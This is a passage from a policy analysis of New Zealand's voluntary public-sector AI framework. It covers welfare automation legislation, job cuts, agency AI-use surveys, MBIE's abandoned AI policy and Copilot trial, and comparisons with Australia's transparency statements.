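Some tension remains, because Lensen listed biased decision-making among the harms that regulation should address, and government agencies make decisions too. But neither document defends the present arrangement. Knott told the Science Media Centre that New Zealand does not need its own AI Act governing how multinational companies develop AI, but fully supported a national oversight body. Mitchell (2026) reported in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* that Knott was among the academics calling for a national AI office in September 2026.

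### Keeping officials in charge

The Maxim Institute, a think tank that the public servants' union describes as conservative, also supports firmer rules. In *Algorithmic Government*, a discussion paper for the institute, Henderson and Scrimgeour (2026) want the state to use AI for high-volume administrative work such as handling documents. But they fear "post-democratic drift", in which officials remain formally in charge while opaque systems come to make the real decisions.

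One recommendation is that officials record their own judgement on important decisions before they see what the AI suggests. This is a sensible answer to the risk that people will approve whatever a computer recommends. But AI would then save much less time, because officials would still have to work through each case. Ministers who want AI to reduce staffing would have to accept smaller savings or limit the rule to a few kinds of decision.

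Henderson and Scrimgeour also recommend a public register of government AI, compulsory audits of whether systems affect Māori rights or interests, and contracts that let agencies inspect a supplier's system and move it elsewhere. Agencies could adopt much of this voluntarily, but Henderson and Scrimgeour want firmer requirements because an agency that depends on one supplier may later be unable to check or replace that supplier's system.

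### The welfare automation law

In late May 2026, days before the institute released the paper, Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act, which lets the Ministry of Social Development automate many more welfare decisions. The Act went through all stages under urgency, with no public submissions, according to CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026).

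It is only partly accurate to say that the law lets AI decide benefits. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reported that the ministry said it would not use generative AI. Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* describes the new automation as rules-based. A system that only applies fixed rules might not count as AI under the framework's definition, in which case the framework would not cover it.

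The Ministry of Social Development explained its plans in a disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), dated three weeks before the law passed. If beneficiaries confirm that their details are correct, a computer can continue their payments at the same rate. If they do not respond to a review in time, the computer can suspend their payments. It can also remove a child from a caregiver's benefit when the child turns 18, unless the caregiver shows that the child is still a dependent student.

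The power is broader than these plans. The ministry can approve an automated system "to make any decision, exercise any power" under the provisions the law specifies. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the Bill's stronger safeguards but remained concerned about this general power. The ministry had not consulted Māori specifically, although it acknowledged that they are overrepresented in the welfare system.

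The Public Service Association (PSA) compared the law to Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used averaged income figures to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. The PSA's *Government Cuts* (2026) said New Zealand was "charging down the same path". The comparison is too strong for the uses the ministry has described, because continuing an unchanged payment doesn't require estimating anyone's income. Automatic suspension is more worrying, because someone in hospital might miss the letters and lose their income even if the system worked as designed.

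The ministry responds that it will normally give at least 20 working days' notice and let people reply online, by phone or by post. Its automated decision-making standard also requires substantial human involvement if the ministry can't sufficiently reduce a system's unintended bias. The law expands who the ministry must consult on the standard and sets out what the standard must take into account.

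Louise Upston, the minister responsible, said in the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* that the ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them straightforward. That is a good reason to automate some of them, but not to skip public submissions. The law supports ministers' argument that Parliament can write specific rules where automation needs them, but it also shows that legislating does not guarantee careful scrutiny.

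### Labour's AI office and the election

Before the November 2026 election, the opposition Labour Party promised to give AI policy a more central role. RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) reports that an Office of AI inside the Prime Minister's department would coordinate policy and develop standards. Labour also promised to give the public service "clear expectations" about human oversight, accountability and privacy, and to look into the full lifetime cost of adopting AI.

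It is unclear whether agencies would have had to meet these expectations. An office close to the Prime Minister might have more influence than the GCDO, but Labour could have created one and still left the framework voluntary.

Labour is unlikely to get the chance soon. The final count on 27 November gave Luxon's centre-right coalition 65 seats, one short of a majority, according to Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). Labour and its likely partners could not form a government even with the centrist Opportunity Party, whose support Luxon needs. On 30 November Luxon was still caretaker prime minister, and Oliver (2026) wrote in *Kingmaker or spoiler?* that a new government was unlikely before the new year. Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026) reported that another election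 was possible.

### Pressure to move faster

Finance Minister Nicola Willis thinks the public service has been far too cautious. In May 2026 she announced that 8,700 public service jobs would go by 2029 and criticised agencies' "dangerously slow take-up of digital and AI technologies". Delay does harm people, who wait longer for payments when staff process simple cases by hand and may never learn that a faster system was possible.

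RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026) traced the plan for job cuts through 16 official documents. The core public service had about 64,500 staff early in the year, and officials were working on a target of 60,000 by 2029. Three weeks before the Budget, Paul Goldsmith, the minister for the public service and digitising government, told them to consider 55,000. The officials warned that this could increase the risks to performance and suggested taking until 2031.

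Public Service Commissioner Brian Roche backed 55,000 by 2029 and was open to going lower. He told Goldsmith that the plan would need "a higher risk tolerance" and a much more "aggressive/targeted approach to AI". Roche is also the Government Chief Digital Officer, so the official now responsible for the framework is pressing agencies to adopt AI faster and accept more risk.

The framework itself is unlikely to be causing delays, because it bans nothing and does not require agencies to seek approval. ITP noted that agencies named skills as the biggest barrier in the GCDO's survey. Job cuts could make the skills problem worse. The Public Service Commission warned ministers that careless back-office reductions might harm services and "the uptake of new technology".

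Roche's plan also includes merging agencies, sharing technology and stopping some programmes, so AI isn't meant to replace all 8,700 workers. RNZ found little detailed modelling of the savings or of what using more AI would cost, and officials had blanked out most of one key document. As a result, the public can't tell how many of the job cuts depend on AI working as hoped. The PSA welcomed AI that makes staff more productive, but called cutting the jobs and hoping AI would fill the gap "a gamble".

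### Do the framework's promises to workers apply?

The framework is relevant to this plan because its principles cover labour rights, an equitable transition and consultation with staff. The GCDO also says on the web page that it wants the results for public service workers to be "positive and equitable". To follow the framework, an agency that wanted to replace a claims team with an AI system should consult the team beforehand and consider what would happen to the people who lost their jobs.

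But staff could not use the framework to stop the cuts or demand retraining. Their enforceable rights come from employment law and their employment agreements. "Worker engagement" gives them even less to rely on, because it belongs to the social licence pillar, where the GCDO aims to understand how to build support for government AI.

The timing also weakens consultation, because ministers set the overall reduction first. A team can comment on how its agency plans to meet the target, but the framework gives it no say over the target itself. Labour did not guarantee jobs either. Its technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, told RNZ that nobody could promise that no public servant would lose a job because of AI, but he wanted people to keep making the decisions that directly affect others' lives.

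## What agencies have done since

Willis complained about slow adoption in a year when agencies reported twice as many uses of AI as the year before. The official surveys count AI projects but contain little about how agencies control them, so it is harder to tell whether oversight kept up.

### Five times as many uses in two years

Each year the office of the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) asks agencies to list their AI use cases, meaning every application of AI that they are planning, trying out or running. The GCDO's *Full results* for 2024, from about six months before the framework, covered 108 use cases at 37 of the 50 agencies surveyed. The GCDO's 2025 *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* went to a wider range of organisations, 70 of which reported a total of 272 use cases. The Government Digital Delivery Agency's 2026 survey of the same name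 counted 545 from 59 organisations. The averages and percentages in the table are calculated from these totals.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations reporting | 37 | 70 | 59 |
| Use cases | 108 | 272 | 545 |
| Use cases per organisation | 2.9 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| Operational use cases | 15 | 55 | 167 |
| Operational share | 14% | 20% | 31% |

Public service organisations, excluding the wider public sector, reported 207 AI use cases in 2025 and 432 in 2026. The change in who answered doesn't explain this rise, because 44 of these organisations took part in 2025 and only 42 in 2026. The increase between 2024 and 2025 is less certain because the GCDO surveyed a broader group in 2025.

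A use case can also be almost any size. ACC's system for accepting simple injury claims, in use since September 2018 according to RNZ's *New Zealand public services reveal details about their AI use* (2025), could count as one use case, and so could a few staff trying out a chatbot. Littlewood and colleagues noted that many of the 2025 entries were duplicates. If 30 agencies each started using the same tool to summarise meetings, the total could rise by 30.

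Agencies describe their own projects, and the published totals do not show which projects an agency checked against the framework. Outsiders have had trouble getting the data behind those totals. In an official information request titled *2025 cross-agency AI usage survey raw data*, Marcus (2026) asked Internal Affairs for the 2025 responses by agency. The department did not send the data, but promised a link to the survey responses in May 2026, about nine months after it announced the results.

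### Did the framework cause the growth?

Nobody can properly test whether the framework affected agencies' use of AI, because the GCDO gave the framework to every agency at once and left no comparison group. There is also no count of use cases from before 2024, so nobody can tell whether growth sped up after January 2025.

Agencies had reasons besides the framework to use more AI. The tools improved, ministers wanted savings, and software companies added AI to products that agencies already had. Te Puni Kōkiri (2025), the Ministry of Māori Development, released on request a privacy assessment of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The assessment dates from February 2024, almost a year before the framework. At that time the ministry had told staff not to use large language models for work, but knew that some were using Copilot anyway. It had been unable to turn off the AI chat feature in Microsoft's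 Edge browser.

The surveys contain one hint that central guidance helped. In 2024, problems with policies and guidance tied as the second most common barrier to using AI, with 21 responses, one fewer than skills. The framework and the Responsible AI Guidance then came out, and the GCDO's 2025 list of the main barriers included skills, cost, security and privacy, but not guidance. Agencies may therefore have found a lack of guidance less of a problem, although that doesn't mean they followed the guidance they had.

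In 2026 the Government Digital Delivery Agency (GDDA) reported the first significant fall in several barriers to AI use: lack of staff capability, security and privacy concerns, and lack of understanding or support inside agencies. Agencies still mentioned skills, cost and security most often as problems. The GDDA partly credited leadership, guidance and training for the fall, but staff may simply have become used to the tools.

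It also named three harder problems that remain: public acceptance (which the framework calls social licence), the reliability of AI, and data sovereignty (who controls data and under which country's laws). Few people know enough about government AI to accept or reject it. In a poll by the research company Kantar, 41% of people had heard that the public sector used AI but didn't know how, and another 49% knew only a little.

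### Untrained staff in early 2025

The Public Service Association surveyed about 900 members and published the results in April 2025, less than three months after the framework was released. According to the PSA's *Worker involvement critical in developing AI for the good of Aotearoa* (2025), 94% of the workers who used AI had started using it on their own initiative. The NZ Herald reported that 58% of respondents said nobody had told them what information they must not upload to public tools such as ChatGPT. Only 8% said their workplace had a process for raising suspected failures in AI decision-making.

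News reports disagree about another widely repeated figure, 12%. The NZ Herald described it as the share of AI users who had received training at work. RNZ's *AI widely used in public sector, survey finds* (2025) described it as the share of members whose workplace had an AI policy, and said a further 45% were unsure. The Herald is probably right, because the union's release also linked the 12% to training. Tweedie, the consultant who had called the framework short on detail, pointed out that only 30% of those with training had learned about AI and privacy, which works out to fewer than 4% of AI users.

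These are poor results for a government that wanted staff to use AI safely, but they are closer to a baseline than a test of the framework, because agencies had had little time to act on it. The sample was also limited to union members, including community service workers, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. Respondents were not hostile to AI, though, as 81% said it helped them do parts of their job more effectively.

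The Public Service Commission's 2025 census found that a third of public servants had used AI for work and 14% used it regularly. Most were therefore not yet regular users when the union asked its questions, and agencies still had time to train them before AI use became routine.

### The ministry that dropped its AI policy

MBIE, which published the national AI strategy, is the best-documented case of an agency deciding against its own AI policy. *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* (Pennington, 2026) describes the decision using documents that RNZ obtained under the Official Information Act. The ministry took more than 100 working days to release them, about five times as long as it should have.

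According to the PSA, staff got Copilot in May 2025 and the union learned of it only the day before. Around the same time, a new internal AI Council told the ministry to write a policy on responsible use. A working group from six units, including legal, ethics and privacy, worked on the policy. The ministry consulted staff from December 2025 until late January 2026.

Almost 90 submissions came in from staff and the union. They raised concerns about:

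- how the ministry would assess risks and approve uses of AI
- what training and guidance staff would get
- the draft's lack of attention to Māori data sovereignty and the Treaty of Waitangi.

An internal memo said the submissions had "provided useful insight". In March 2026 the ministry abandoned the policy without telling the staff whom it had consulted. It said it wanted to "normalise" AI and manage it through its existing oversight of technology.

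This has some merit, because Copilot is part of ordinary office software and a separate AI policy might have repeated the ministry's rules on privacy and security. Ministers made a similar case for relying on existing law. MBIE had also given staff guidance on Copilot Chat in 2025, in line with its policy on acceptable use of IT. But staff had asked questions that they evidently thought the existing rules did not answer. The ministry dropped the policy without replying, which left them to guess how it would approve a riskier use, or what it expected of them when they handled Māori data.

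The decision broke no rule, because the framework does not require agencies to have an AI policy.

### Seven people and a chatbot

Also in March, the ministry and Victoria University of Wellington ran a trial of using Copilot to draft ministers' replies to letters from the public. Templer and Jackson described it in *Assessing the use of CoPilot to enhance Ministerial processes*. The team tested three ways of instructing Copilot on 30 cases and picked the best. Seven people then used it to draft replies to simple, moderate and difficult letters. Four of them had supporting material, such as earlier replies and policy documents, and three did not.

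Experts and managers marked each draft out of 30 for quality, relevance, accuracy, tone, completeness and fit with policy. The table gives averages worked out from the individual marks.

| Letter | With supporting material | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 28.3 | 18.0 |
| Moderate | 27.0 | 24.3 |
| Difficult | 24.3 | 23.3 |

The supporting material seems to have helped most with simple letters, perhaps because those mainly need the right standard answer. But when an average is based on only three or four marks, one bad draft can change it a lot, and the participants also differed in experience. Templer and Jackson reported that Copilot made drafting four to ten times faster, but called that figure anecdotal.

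They also reported that every simple and moderate draft written with supporting material was ready for sign-off. But the assessment report that Pennington obtained listed invented generalisations, the wrong tone, unfilled placeholders and "portfolio overreach". The last presumably means that a reply strayed outside the minister's responsibilities, for example by promising action that only another minister could take.

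Most staff accepted Copilot's first draft or made only minor edits, which the assessment said increased the risk of errors. The Ministry for Regulation has warned regulators about this habit. The assessment relied on the ministry's "robust human review step" to limit this risk. Yet Templer and Jackson proposed a new process with far fewer people, in which non-experts would write the drafts and subject experts would sign them off. That could work if the experts had time to read carefully, but they would be reading drafts by people less able to spot mistakes.

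The trial team advised the ministry to develop a "governance and transparency framework" and to tell the public about its use of Copilot before anyone complained. In interviews, the team had found that staff were unsure when to tell ministers or people who wrote to the ministry that they had used Copilot. The GCDO had published a principle on this more than a year earlier, but it evidently had not settled the question at MBIE.

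### From drafting to agents

The team also recommended that the ministry move towards AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps with less human direction. An agent would sort letters by difficulty, look up the policy, choose a suitable prompt and write a first draft for a person to review. The ministry could later consider agents for briefings and Cabinet papers.

MBIE told RNZ in December that these were not its own recommendations, but did not say whether it had accepted them. It described its work on agents as separate and still at the testing stage. Templer and Jackson's account suggests a closer link. They say the ministry was extending Copilot drafting to more portfolios and had shared information from the trial to help design the agents, with testing due from November 2026.

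MBIE's partner in that work is the GDDA, which now looks after the framework. The agency responsible for the government's AI principles was helping a ministry that had just abandoned its own AI policy to build a more autonomous system. The GDDA had an obvious opportunity to ask for a policy first, and there is no sign that it did. The agents may still be safe, and the GDDA may well insist on good controls.

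The PSA's national secretary, Fleur Fitzsimons, told Pennington that the ministry had not informed the union about the trial or involved it in plans to expand AI. A seven-person trial may be too small a change to call for the consultation the framework promises, but replacing the way the ministry answers its mail surely does call for it.

### Agencies that use the framework

Not every agency is like MBIE. The Social Investment Agency (2026), a small agency that works on social services and data, released its June 2025 AI policy in response to an information request. The policy adopts the framework's five principles by name and turns them into instructions. For instance, the framework's call for human oversight becomes "people always make the final decisions, not AI".

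Although the framework is voluntary for the agency, its staff must follow the resulting rules. They must complete AI training, use only approved tools and declare how AI contributed to their work. They may use AI on internal documents only through the agency's secure platform, and may not use it on anything above a certain level of secrecy. They may never use AI to analyse personal data. A governance group oversees these rules, and the agency may treat improper use as a serious matter.

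This is the clearest evidence that the framework has influenced an agency, but it only shows what the policy requires. In practice, the agency gave all staff the free version of Copilot at the end of 2025, although that tool was not on the policy's approved list. In January 2026 the agency was still waiting for the results of the Ministry of Social Development's security certification of Copilot.

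The framework's influence is less evident at other agencies. The Ministry for Regulation (2025) listed the framework among the AI guidance it uses. It had 109 paid Copilot licences but withheld its risk assessments on security grounds. Te Puni Kōkiri's AI principles and policy are dated 28 February 2025, a month after the framework. The framework may have prompted them, but Te Puni Kōkiri had planned a year earlier to update its staff guidance, so it might have written a policy anyway.

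Before the framework was published, many agencies already had AI policies. In the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Full results* for 2023, most respondents that used AI or planned to do so had an AI policy or guidance. The fact that an agency has a policy in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the framework had an effect. A policy that borrows the framework's principles, like the Social Investment Agency's, is much better evidence, but it would take a survey of agencies' policies to show how common that is.

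### An office with "paper mandates"

If the framework has had an uneven effect, one reason may be that the office behind it, the GDDA, has little power over agencies. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that the GDDA had "only paper mandates" and very limited control over what agencies fund, design and buy. Large agencies often bypassed it. One agency head recalled that the GDDA had offered independent views but mostly "helped us to admire the problem". Technology suppliers told the reviewers that agencies were working out how to use AI on their own, without central guidance or a clear position on AI agents. The framework and its accompanying guidance had been out for more than a year by then, but the suppliers may have meant that agencies lacked technical and commercial help.

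The reviewers had three weeks and relied on documents and interviews with agencies, suppliers and foreign counterparts. They quoted people anonymously and did not examine how agencies used the framework. One reviewer, Justin Gray, used to run the technology company Datacom (Public Service Commission, 2026). Much of the report takes the viewpoint of people who sell to government or manage large projects. Its finding about weak influence is still credible, because agencies and suppliers made similar complaints and Cabinet had said in 2025 that the GCDO's mandates had not worked well.

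The reviewers pointed to Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which, like the GDDA, has no statutory powers but takes part in decisions on technology spending. An Australian department that ignores its advice may find it harder to get money for a project. The reviewers did not conclude that the GDDA needed a new law. New Zealand could do the same for AI by, for example, refusing to fund a system until the agency had assessed its risks. This would make parts of the framework hard to ignore, though it would remain formally voluntary.

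### Australia's transparency statements

Under the responsible AI policy of Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, most federal departments must name an official accountable for carrying out the policy and publish a statement on how they use AI. New Zealand's framework encourages disclosure but requires neither.

A compulsory statement can still be uninformative. The APS AI Tracker, a website that records changes to the statements, marks wording that agencies share. Its *Department of Industry, Science and Resources* page marks only a couple of headings and a reference to the government's AI policy. The department wrote most of the text itself, and greatly expanded it in August 2026. The department promises that a person will review AI output before it informs a decision, and that members of the public do not deal directly with its AI systems. But most of the uses it describes, such as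 "drafting and summarising documents", would fit almost any office.

The prime minister's department took longer to revise its statement. According to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet*, which uses an AI model to summarise changes, the department replaced its February 2025 statement with one dated May 2026. The new version names the accountable official, provides for a yearly review, and adds commitments, including that AI must not make the final decision on government advice or services.

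New Zealand's Social Investment Agency disclosed more specific facts than the Australian industry department. It named the Oracle system that reads its invoices, said a person would check each invoice until the agency trusted the results, and gave the number of staff with access to its secure AI platform. But it disclosed these facts because someone had asked, and a New Zealander who wants the same facts about another agency has to make another request and may wait 100 working days for the answer.
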